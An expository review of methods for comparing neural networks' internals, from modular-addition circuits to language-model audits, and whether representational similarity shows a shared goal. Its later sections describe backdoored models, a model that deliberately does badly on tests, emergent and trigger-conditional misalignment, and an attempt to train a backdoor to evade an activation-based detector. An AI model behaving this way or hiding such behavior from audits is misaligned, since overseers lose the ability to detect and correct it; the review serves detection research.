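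Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test. They reduced each network's encoding of the numbers to one circle and checked which sums it still got right. In a network with attention fixed to be uniform, accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In a network with ordinary attention, which can multiply, accuracy didn't depend on the distance. With three circles, the uniform-attention network got 91.4% of sums right and the ordinary one got all of them. The pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variance in the uniform-attention network's one-circle outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

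Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

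The networks do something similar but less exact. Each hidden unit's input rises and falls in a wave as the numbers increase, and the unit is active only for a limited set of possible answers. Units with waves of other frequencies are active for other sets, and the right answer is the one that fits their combined activity best. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only logarithmically with the number of possible answers. The counts in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention closely followed a logarithmic curve. On this view, the clock and the pizza are like two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists of places to visit differently.

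In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and analyzed all the first-layer hidden units that shared a frequency as a group. In both the clock network and the pizza network, those units' summed inputs formed the same flat disc, with two principal components accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Averaging two points on a circle produces this disc, so by this analysis the "clock" network also used the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

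Their proof assumes that each unit's total input is a wave in the first number plus a wave of the same frequency in the second, which is approximately true of these networks. But not every network formed a disc. One that received the two encoded numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider this a more general form of the same structure, because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc.

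In less than three years, researchers described the same kinds of network as having two algorithms, two versions of one algorithm, and one algorithm with no clock in it, even though the full task has only 3,481 possible inputs. The three descriptions partly concern different levels, and the later ones don't invalidate the earlier damage test, in which networks cut down to one circle failed on different sums. The networks are the same for someone who wants to know the general strategy, but someone who plans to compress them would be wise to treat them as different.

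Showing a shared mechanism is probably no easier in a large model. Cao and Yamins doubt that systems such as the visual cortex have a concise algorithm. If large language models also lack one, researchers may be able to show that two models share the steps for a particular behavior but have no short description of each whole model to compare.

### Same score, different organization

The digit networks of Bertram and colleagues, described earlier, show that networks can be organized very differently and still score the same. Twenty were ordinary, and another 20 had an added training objective that pushed hidden units to specialize in particular digits. Both kinds identified about 98.5% of the digits correctly.

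Bertram and colleagues compared how the units were organized in different networks. They represented each unit as a point, with units that respond to the same inputs close together, and then measured how well the shape formed by one network's points fits the shape formed by another's.

| Average for each group | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized units |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
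| Similarity of organization with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that different digits rely on | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

CKA did not detect the change in organization at all, partly because rotating a layer does not affect CKA but can turn specialized units into mixed ones.

It is less clear how far the change in organization amounts to a change in mechanism. The overlap figure comes from gradients, which estimate each unit's contribution to an answer without switching the unit off. The overlap fell reliably but not by much, and the networks' accuracy on blurred digits differed by less than four percentage points. Bertram and colleagues say that their measure doesn't identify causal circuits. The experiment is strong evidence that organization can change while CKA stays the same, but weaker evidence that the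 networks process digits by very different steps.

They also found that a few cells can be enough for a high score. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5% of the cells scored close to the maximum on every measure they plotted when compared with the whole population. For RSA and CKA, even randomly chosen cells scored that high. A high score between two systems could therefore come from a small part of each, without showing what the rest is doing.

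### Language models before and after a decision

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a similar gap in language models. They gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, commonsense and common misconceptions to 16 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found the first layer at which a linear readout could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They called the layers before that layer pre-decision and the rest post-decision.

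Across all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, CKA averaged 0.875 before the decision layer and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in a problem similarly but work out their answers differently.

The drop is large and appeared in nearly every pair, but Usama and Chang used uncorrected CKA with only 800 problems, so an unknown part of the 0.875 may be due to chance. The drop also depends on how the layers are grouped. In a separate analysis in the same paper, CKA for deep layers was 0.917, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the grouping matters a great deal. Also, the layer at which someone can predict that an answer will be right is not necessarily the layer at which the model determines that answer.

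Their comparison with untrained models is a bigger problem for claims of shared reasoning. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had 0.612. Untrained models can't solve the problems, so their high score can't come from a shared way of solving them. Usama and Chang attribute the high score to the common transformer design and infer that training makes models less similar.

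That inference may go too far. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an even larger gap in one pair of small models. Their middle layers had a CKA of about 0.01 when trained and 0.8 when untrained. He attributes the gap to a few directions with very large activations, which dominate CKA in trained models. Mutual nearest neighbors is much less sensitive to such directions, and by that measure the trained models were three to six times as similar as the untrained ones. But Usama and Chang found untrained models more similar by nearest neighbors too. Until someone explains the disagreement, it is safer to conclude only that a raw CKA score between language models means little without the score for untrained versions of the same models.

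Usama and Chang's main finding is that models had more similar representations on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). If similar representations reflected a shared grasp of the problem, we would expect the opposite. But the pattern was clear only for science and misconceptions. It was negligible for commonsense and reversed for mathematics (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones). Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

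The researchers also tested whether models use the information they share. A readout trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little shared information to begin with. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on which problems the researchers included.

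Usama and Chang take this to mean that the models share information about correctness without using it. The readout may instead have detected something like how difficult a question looks, and a model could lose that information and still give the same answer. Either way, a successful readout isn't evidence of mechanism, because only an intervention can show whether the network uses what the readout finds.

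### Swapping activations between runs

Removing information is a crude intervention, because a damaged network can fail for many reasons. Replacing the information with a different value allows a more exact prediction. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. She also thinks she knows which units hold the intermediate sum. She runs the network on 5 + 6 + 1 and saves those units' activations, which should represent 11. Then she runs it on 2 + 3 + 4 and overwrites the same units with the saved values. If she is right, the network will output 15, which is 11 + 4. If the units don't affect the answer, it will still output 9.

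This procedure is an interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. It tests a causal claim because the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer, not just an error. To compare two networks, a researcher can run the test on each. If both match the same algorithm's predictions over many swaps, they share a mechanism at the level of that algorithm, even if the intermediate sum is in five units of one network and spread over two hundred in the other.

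The researcher still has to decide where the intermediate value is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines an explanation of a network as an algorithm plus a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. If any mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm will fit.

The adding network shows why. Suppose the researcher looks for the intermediate sum in the input layer, where three units hold the three numbers. She sets the sum of the first two to 11 by changing the first from 2 to 8 and leaving the second at 3. The network receives 8, 3 and 4, outputs 15, and passes the test. But every network that adds correctly would pass, whatever steps it uses. A rival's hypothesis that the network adds the second and third numbers first could also pass at this layer, if the rival changed the second number instead.

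The same trick can work deeper in the network if the map is flexible enough. As long as a layer's activations still identify the input, the map can recover the input, calculate the intermediate value itself, and replace the activations with those for another input that produces the desired value. The researcher then credits the network with a calculation that the map performed.

A more convincing test uses a layer from which the original numbers can no longer be recovered individually. If the activations for 2 + 3 + 4 and 1 + 4 + 4 are identical there, the layer has kept the sum of the first two numbers but lost the numbers themselves. The rival account fails there because no map can recover the sum of the second and third numbers. Researchers can also use only simple maps, choose the map on some inputs, and test it on others. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because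 researchers still have to decide how simple the map must be.

### Stitching models together

Stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, tests whether the second can use the first's representation. The researcher freezes both parts and trains a small connecting layer between them. If the combination does the task nearly as well as the originals, the first network's representation contains what the second's later layers need, in a form the connecting layer can translate.

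Usama and Chang cite earlier stitching experiments that succeeded when the networks were joined at an early or middle layer and failed when they were joined at a late one, which fits their claim that models diverge as they approach an answer. But stitching can also succeed between networks that rely on different information. Dujmović and colleagues trained image classifiers to use a single added pixel. The early layers of such a classifier pass on only the pixel's location. From this, the connecting layer can learn to turn "cat" pixels into the activations that a normal network produces for a typical cat, and do the same for the other nine categories. The stitched network could then classify photographs with the pixel almost perfectly, even though half of it came from a network that never learned what cats look like.

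Testing the stitched network on photographs without the pixel would reveal the difference. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because the networks may use different information or the connecting layer may be too simple or poorly trained.

### Moving activations between language models

Copying activations from one language model into another combines the two ideas. The models have different units, so a researcher first has to learn a translation between them. Cárdenas Piepereit took four models from different companies and trained small networks to translate one model's middle-layer activations into another's.

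In the first check, a translated question had to land nearest to its match among 20 test questions in the target model. For three pairs of ordinary text-generating models, it did so 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, whose target model reads text in both directions at once, the translation did no better than chance.

He then tested whether the three successful translations could affect what the target model wrote. He gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:" and, at a middle layer, replaced the last token's activations with the other model's translated activations for a question. The target model then wrote 25 tokens, and he checked whether the text was closest to the original question. As a control, he inserted the translated activations for a different question.

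| From | To | Correct match before generating | Correct match after generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% |

Only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 worked. The 23.3% is 7 of 30 trials, compared with none in the control, and it barely reached statistical significance. The 30 trials used ten questions, each repeated three times, so a replication with more questions could easily change the number.

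Mistral was the target in the pair with the best translation score before generating, yet nothing carried over into its text. If this holds up in larger tests, researchers won't be able to infer that one model can act on what another has computed just because their activations match well.

The failures don't show that Mistral works differently from the other two models. Cárdenas Piepereit changed one position at one layer, and Mistral may rely more on other positions, or the inserted activations may have been too unlike its usual ones. A successful transfer wouldn't prove a shared mechanism either, because the small nonlinear network that does the translation may produce some of the effect. He claims only to have transferred a pattern of activity that has an effect, not its meaning.

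### Where fine-tuning changes a model

Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is easier because the two have the same units and usually need no translation. An auditor might start by computing a similarity score at every layer and focusing on the layers that changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) give a reason to do more than this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*.

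They fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on six datasets covering translation, question answering and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns and representations had changed. They then estimated which connections in the fine-tuned model mattered to the task by calculating how much worse the output would be if a given connection carried activations from a corrupted version of the input. The corruption might, for example, mask out the words that express an opinion.

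The 400 connections with the highest importance scores were enough to preserve at least 90% of the original performance. Because the scores were approximations, Li and colleagues checked them with activation patching. Replacing the activations carried by these connections reduced performance far more than replacing those carried by an equal number of random connections.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. The largest changes in representation were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but overall the size of a layer's change was only weakly related to its causal importance. An auditor who looked only at the layers with the lowest similarity could therefore miss those that matter most causally.

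Two tasks can also depend on many of the same components without sharing a mechanism that helps both. The more the important components for two dissimilar tasks overlapped, the more fine-tuning on one task tended to harm the other. Li and colleagues checked this by freezing the shared components during fine-tuning, which recovered part of the lost performance. Adapting these components to one task had evidently made them work less well for the other.

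Li and colleagues measured which parts the fine-tuned model uses, but those may not be the parts whose changes altered its behavior. A layer can be essential before and after fine-tuning and contribute nothing to the difference, while a small change elsewhere causes all of it. To find the change that matters, an auditor could copy activations between the two versions. Suppose the old model refuses a dangerous request and the new one answers it. She runs both on the request and, at one layer, replaces the new model's activations for every token with the old model's. If the new model now refuses, its later layers can still turn the old representation into a refusal, so the important change came earlier. If it still answers, something in the later layers has changed too. She can repeat this at different depths to narrow the search to a few layers, and then to particular attention heads or MLP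 units.

She would have to do this with many requests, since a small sample may miss a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. She should also copy the new model's activations into the old model at the same layer. If the old model then answers the dangerous request, she has much better evidence that she has found the cause than if the swap works only one way.

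## What it takes to show a shared goal

Suppose the swaps work in both directions, and the auditor learns that both versions of a model refuse dangerous requests through the same few attention heads. She now knows how they refuse, but not whether the goal is to prevent harm, to please whoever rates the answers, or whether there is any goal at all. Each possibility would lead to different behavior in situations she hasn't tested.

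### Three things called a goal

Suppose a delivery robot runs on a neural network. During training, its developers rewarded it whenever the company's computer recorded a parcel as delivered. It now gets parcels to customers even when it has to go around roadworks or try a side door. One unit in its network is active whenever a customer has the parcel.

The robot's "goal" could mean three things here: the training objective, which was to get deliveries recorded; the internal variable that stands for a customer having the parcel; or a disposition to bring about that outcome across varied circumstances. An auditor cares most about the disposition, because it covers what the robot would do somewhere new.

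The three don't always occur together. If every delivery recorded in training also really happened, the reward doesn't determine whether the robot came to pursue recorded deliveries or real ones. The unit may have no effect on what the robot does. And a robot could get parcels to customers through many separate habits, without any variable that represents the outcome.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics to separate the form of a goal from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the rewards are the form. The meaning is a ranking of policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the policies that the rewards as a whole favor.

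Different numbers can express the same goal. In decision theory, a classic result is that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change its preferences, but multiplying them by −1 reverses every preference.

### From a high score to a shared goal

An argument that starts from a similarity score and ends with a shared goal needs three premises:

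1. Models with a high similarity score hold similar information about the inputs.
2. Models that hold similar information use it in similar ways.
3. Models that use information in similar ways have the same goal.

The first is often true, provided that the score is well above its chance level and no confound in the probe set explains it.

The third fails even in simple cases. A second delivery robot with the same training might aim to get deliveries recorded rather than to make them. It would use its map, the address and the traffic reports exactly as the first robot does, because on an ordinary day the only way to get a delivery recorded is to make it.

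The second premise can fail completely. Two systems can hold exactly the same information and use it for opposite ends.

### Playing to win and playing to lose

Suppose two chess programs have networks that are identical up to the last hidden layer. For each legal move, that layer computes v, the program's chance of winning after the move. One program plays the move with the highest v to win, while the other plays the move with the lowest v so that beginners can beat it. To lose on purpose, the second program has to evaluate positions as well as the first does.

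Every hidden layer is the same in both programs, so RSA, CKA and linear predictivity all give perfect scores. The programs differ only in the weight from v to a final unit that rates the move. That weight is 1 in the first program and −1 in the second, and both programs play the move with the highest rating.

| Move | v in both programs | Rating when playing to win | Rating when playing to lose |
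|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a rook | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Defends a pawn | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Loses the queen | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Comparing the rating units doesn't reveal the difference either. The distances between the moves are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 in both programs, so RSA with Euclidean distances gives 1. CKA multiplies the two columns together and squares the result, which removes the minus sign, so it also gives 1. Linear predictivity is perfect because a weight of −1 turns one column into the other. Replacing v with −v is a reflection, and all three measures ignore reflections.

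They have good reason to. A program that plays to win could just as well store its chance of losing and play the move with the lowest number. Its unit would hold 1 − v, which is also a reflection of v, yet it would play the same moves as the first program. The sign of a unit says nothing about a goal until someone checks what the rest of the network does with it. (Allowing rotations but forbidding reflections wouldn't help in most layers. If a layer has an unused direction, a half-turn in the plane of v and that direction also changes v to −v.)

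The similarity measures discard too much information to identify a goal. They give two sets of utilities a perfect score whenever one is a multiple of the other, whether the multiple is positive and the preferences are the same, or negative and the preferences are opposite.

### Comparing every layer up to the output

The programs must differ somewhere, but RSA and CKA can miss the difference even when researchers compare every layer, including the output. Suppose each program outputs a probability for each legal move, and the probe set contains only positions with two legal moves. Where the first program outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the second outputs 0.2 and 0.8. The two programs' output columns are the same except for their order, which RSA and CKA ignore. Both scores are therefore 1, although the programs give the higher probability to different moves in every position.

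With three legal moves, the scores can fall. If the probe set contains every ranking of the moves from best to worst equally often, and the output marks only the chosen move, CKA is 0.25. From that score, a researcher could tell that the programs differ, but not that one is trying to lose.

A direct comparison works much better here, because "the first move" means the same thing in both programs. Checking whether they choose the same moves immediately shows the difference. But this check tests function, and the similarity measures add nothing to it.

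The reply is partly right. The difference is in the weights, and tracing how v affects the choice would reveal it. Copying a higher v into the slot for a bad move makes the first program more likely to play that move and the second less likely. Comparing every layer can support a claim about goals if the comparison includes how each layer affects the next.

Even then, matching outputs wouldn't rescue the third premise. The two delivery robots would give the same outputs on every ordinary route.

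### Similar concepts and shared values

Researchers who connect similar representations with shared values usually make a more modest claim. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system has to represent a situation as people do before it can share their values. Suppose a vegetarian dinner guest leaves the mushrooms on her plate because she mistook them for meat. Her host doesn't know what she thought they were, so he wrongly concludes that she dislikes mushrooms. The paper shows that systems that infer people's goals from their behavior can make similar errors systematically if they ignore people's concepts.

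Other work makes a similar case. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that models with more human-like representations learn human values more safely and efficiently. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) suggests that making a model's representations more like people's could at least prepare it for more targeted interventions on its values.

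This is all consistent with the chess example. Shared concepts may be necessary but not sufficient for shared values, since a con artist needs to know what the victim cares about without sharing those values. Two systems can also have the concepts they need for a goal even if their representational geometries differ.

### One goal, different representations

A small change to an agent's rewards can lower a similarity score without changing the best way to act. Suppose a three-step corridor ends at an exit. One agent gets a reward of 1 for the last step and nothing for any other. A second agent gets the same rewards, plus 1 for every step forward and minus 1 for every step back. The extra rewards total 3 on every route to the exit, so reaching it is still the best thing to do.

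Now suppose each agent has a unit whose activation equals the reward for the current step. For three steps forward and two steps back, the first agent's activations are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the second agent's are 1, 1, 2, −1 and −1. Linear CKA between the two units is 0.44, whereas it was 1 for the chess programs, which had opposite goals.

Without the penalty for stepping back, the second agent could collect rewards forever by pacing back and forth. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to improve on the previous day's time but doesn't mind slowing down. That runner would do best by repeatedly getting slower and then faster again.

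Trained agents can also solve the same task with different internal geometries. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) describes two networks trained to find the goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. The networks had the same design except for their final layers and received the same kind of images, and both learned to solve the maze. One used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. The other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

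The researchers then checked which positions in the maze produced similar activations. Two positions can be structurally equivalent, such as mirror-image branches equally far from the goal, even if one calls for a left turn and the other for a right. DQN's activations were similar for structurally equivalent positions, while PPO's were similar for positions that called for the same action.

These groupings overlap little enough to tell apart. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% were structurally equivalent and 30% shared the best action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared the best action were also structurally equivalent. DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues tested a third algorithm, SARSA, on a smaller version of the maze. SARSA estimates values as DQN does but learns from its current behavior as PPO does. Its representation resembled DQN's, which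 suggests that the difference came from what the algorithms optimize.

The term "training objective" is therefore ambiguous too. In the main comparison, both networks received rewards for reaching the same goal, but their algorithms used those rewards to optimize different quantities. Researchers who try to infer an agent's objective from its geometry may learn more about the algorithm than about the agent's goal.

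The maze experiment shows a shared goal only in a modest sense, because the researchers don't report what either network would do if the goal moved. The networks' representations may also affect later learning. When the researchers moved agents between Atari games, earlier training tended to help DQN agents, but it mostly gave PPO agents no benefit or made them worse. They regard this as a correlation and haven't shown that the representations caused the difference.

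They also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a similar maze in text form. Positions with the same best action had similar activations however the prompt described the maze. Structurally equivalent positions stood out when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, but not when it listed the connections. So the geometry changed with the prompt's format even though the model and task stayed the same.

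### Scores on backdoored and fine-tuned models

Some AI security research assumes a much closer link between similarity and purpose. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that when two models learned from the same data, the CKA between them is proportional to how consistently they perform the same tasks. It adds that a higher CKA implies more similar decisions.

This is false in general. The theorem allows the models to have different objectives, so it would cover two chess programs trained on the same positions, one to win and the other to lose. The converse also fails, since re-coding a hidden layer can lower CKA to 0.02 without changing the network's function. Wang and colleagues themselves list reflections among the changes that CKA ignores.

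Their method doesn't depend on the theorem, though. It is meant to find backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. A customer pays two companies to train the same model separately. An algorithm then searches for a change to the inputs, such as a small patch on each image, that lowers the CKA between the two models while pushing the outputs toward a particular answer. In tests on one kind of image classifier, CKA in the fourth group of layers was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. In the first group, the figures were 0.974 and 0.945.

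The search alone wrongly flagged 10 to 30% of clean models. The full method also fine-tunes each suspect model on clean data and flags it only if the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. In the same tests, this extra step removed all the false alarms and detected as many backdoors as before. CKA helped find suspicious inputs, and a behavioral test confirmed which models had a backdoor. But if both companies had installed the same backdoor, the two models might have agreed even on the trigger.

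CKA is better suited to showing whether one model derives from another, for example when a developer may have copied a competitor's model. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it for this purpose. It compared Llama-2-7b with several descendants, including one for conversation and one for writing code, on 200 samples from a test of truthfulness. At corresponding layers, the descendants had an average CKA of 0.993 with the original. Unrelated models averaged 0.236 across all pairs of layers.

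These scores follow ancestry more closely than purpose. Llama's descendants were trained further with new aims but stayed close to the original. The unrelated models scored far lower, even though they began with the same basic training objective as Llama, predicting text. A fine-tuned model that had acquired a harmful goal could therefore still score above 0.9 against the version an auditor had approved.

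Chance may also account for part of any such score. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that with 200 inputs and layers 8,192 units wide, unrelated random representations have a CKA of 0.976, which falls to 0.001 after debiasing. The unrelated models' low scores suggest that chance contributed much less to the comparison with Llama.

### Where safety training comes undone

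A change in CKA can be informative if the comparison isolates the kind of input that matters. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Afterward, compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one.

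To find the layers involved, the researchers computed 1 − CKA between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning, once for harmful requests and once for harmless ones. They then divided the value for harmful requests by the value for harmless ones. A ratio above 1 means fine-tuning changed the representation of harmful requests more than that of harmless ones. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the smaller model's 36 layers, and at 1.50 in the middle layers of the larger model.

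The ratio corrects for changes unrelated to safety. Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the later layers most, so an auditor who relied on the raw drop in CKA would often focus on those layers. In the larger Qwen model, the ratio was below 1 in the last layers, where the representations of harmless requests had changed more than those of harmful ones.

Zhu and colleagues also trained linear readouts on these layers. After fine-tuning, one readout could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. Another, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it. This would be a real case where the second premise fails, though a readout can't show that the model uses the information the readout detects.

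They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving activations along a direction that separates refusing from complying. In the larger model, penalizing the layers with the highest ratios brought compliance down to 11.3%. In the smaller model, this failed, and compliance returned to 10.0% only after they extended the penalty to twice as many layers. So the peak in the ratio was a useful place to start, but it didn't identify all the layers that mattered.

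The original problem also appeared only in these two models with this training data. It did not appear in a larger Qwen model, in two models from other companies, or in the smaller Qwen model when it learned from a different set of mathematics problems.

### Prompts without the cue

The ratio depends on having harmful requests in the probe set, and some harmful behavior appears only in contexts that an auditor wouldn't think to include. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing in harmless data often hides this misbehavior rather than preventing it.

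After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, were misaligned. When it was instructed to answer in a format used in programming, the rate rose to 22.3%.

The cue doesn't have to be technical. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

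Dubiński and colleagues measured behavior and didn't compute similarity scores. But even a high similarity score on ordinary questions can't show what happens when the cue is present. Adding a few prompts with the cue might not be enough, because a single score combines all the inputs, and a difference on five prompts out of a thousand may hardly affect it.

A better approach is to look for the prompts on which two models differ most. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behavior. They then run both models on new prompts and rank them by how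 much the activations still differ.

One of their test models produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored it on 518 groups of ten prompts and compared each group's score with the average for a set of harmless prompts. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above that average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could have guessed its subject from these scores.

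The activations also differed clearly on the triggers of all eight backdoored models and in a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and in one of them it was close to the harmless average. Haselhorst and colleagues wrote a few of the prompt groups to be near the triggers, which may have made those triggers easier to find.

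They also tried to train the Harry Potter model to evade detection. With the strongest penalty they used, the group that mentioned Harry Potter dropped to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. That is encouraging, although they tested this on only one backdoor.

The method shows where a model behaves unexpectedly but not why. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that it can't establish intent and that finding nothing unexpected doesn't prove a model is safe. The method would also miss a harmful goal that affected the model's activations on ordinary prompts, because the clean model would learn to imitate those activations too.

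### Situations where candidate goals diverge

Better evidence about goals comes from situations in which different goals call for different actions. An auditor of the two delivery robots could list the goals that fit their behavior so far and then look for cases that would distinguish those goals.

| Situation | If the goal is for the customer to have the parcel | If the goal is a recorded delivery |
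|---|---|---|
| Ordinary address | Delivers the parcel and records it | Delivers the parcel and records it |
| Customer has moved next door | Delivers it next door | Leaves it at the old address and records it |
| Recording system is down | Delivers it anyway | Waits until the system is working |

One such case isn't enough, because a robot could go next door out of a simple habit of following the customer's name. The auditor needs many cases that the same goal explains but a habit doesn't.

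Abel and Ho describe a similar test that animal researchers use to separate goals from habits. The researchers teach a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little new training, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing the water. If it keeps going there, it was probably following a habit.

Applying this test to two models requires comparing how their behavior changes. The claim that they share a goal gains support if both switch to the new location and ignore the old one, even when the old one is easier to reach. Matching choices in a fixed maze are very little evidence of a shared goal.

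Behavioral tests have the same weakness as probe sets, since a model may act differently in a context that no one tests. The experiments with insecure code and fish recipes suggest including contexts that resemble each unusual part of the training data, but auditors can do this only if they know what the data contained.

### Interventions on a proposed goal variable

If a unit in the first delivery robot represents the goal, changing the unit should change the robot's behavior predictably. Switching it on while the parcel is still on board should make the robot act as if it had finished. Switching it off after a delivery should make the robot try again, still going around any roadworks. To compare two robots, an auditor would make the corresponding change in each and check whether both responded this way.

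No experiment of quite this kind exists for the misaligned language models described here, but some experiments have intervened on variables that affect misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had an ordinary model read the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's activations between the two readings gave a few directions that represented the kind of speaker. In models that learned to give bad advice, 27.7% of answers to a wide set of questions were misaligned. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

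This is strong evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but they don't represent an outcome the model tries to bring about. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless character. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf tested only one model, so the result may not hold for others.

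Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether misaligned models with similar representations also share the parts that produce their behavior. They fine-tuned separate copies of one small model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model, and compared the effect with that of replacing five random heads from the same layers.

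| Version | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the outputs of the three shared heads from one version into another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of those heads' effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned responses. The versions therefore seem to share part of a mechanism. However, the test used only nine prompts. All three versions also came from the same model, which may be why they share these heads.

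Even so, "misaligned" covers many kinds of bad answer. A model that recommends a dangerous sport and one that recommends a bad investment could both be imitating a careless adviser, with neither pursuing any outcome. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir would have to put the models in situations where giving bad advice and causing harm require different actions, such as a request from someone who will do the opposite of whatever the model recommends.

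### Reference models with known training

Differences in activations can be easier to interpret when a suspect model is compared with models whose training is known. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a misaligned model with the base model and the instruction-tuned model it came from. It measured how far each model's activations on insecure code had moved in the direction that separates the base model from the instruction-tuned one. The misaligned model resembled the instruction-tuned model in the early layers but moved back toward the base model in deeper layers. This suggests that the later fine-tuning had undone part of the instruction tuning, which a single CKA score would not have shown. But a model can resemble the base model in one direction without having the same goals.

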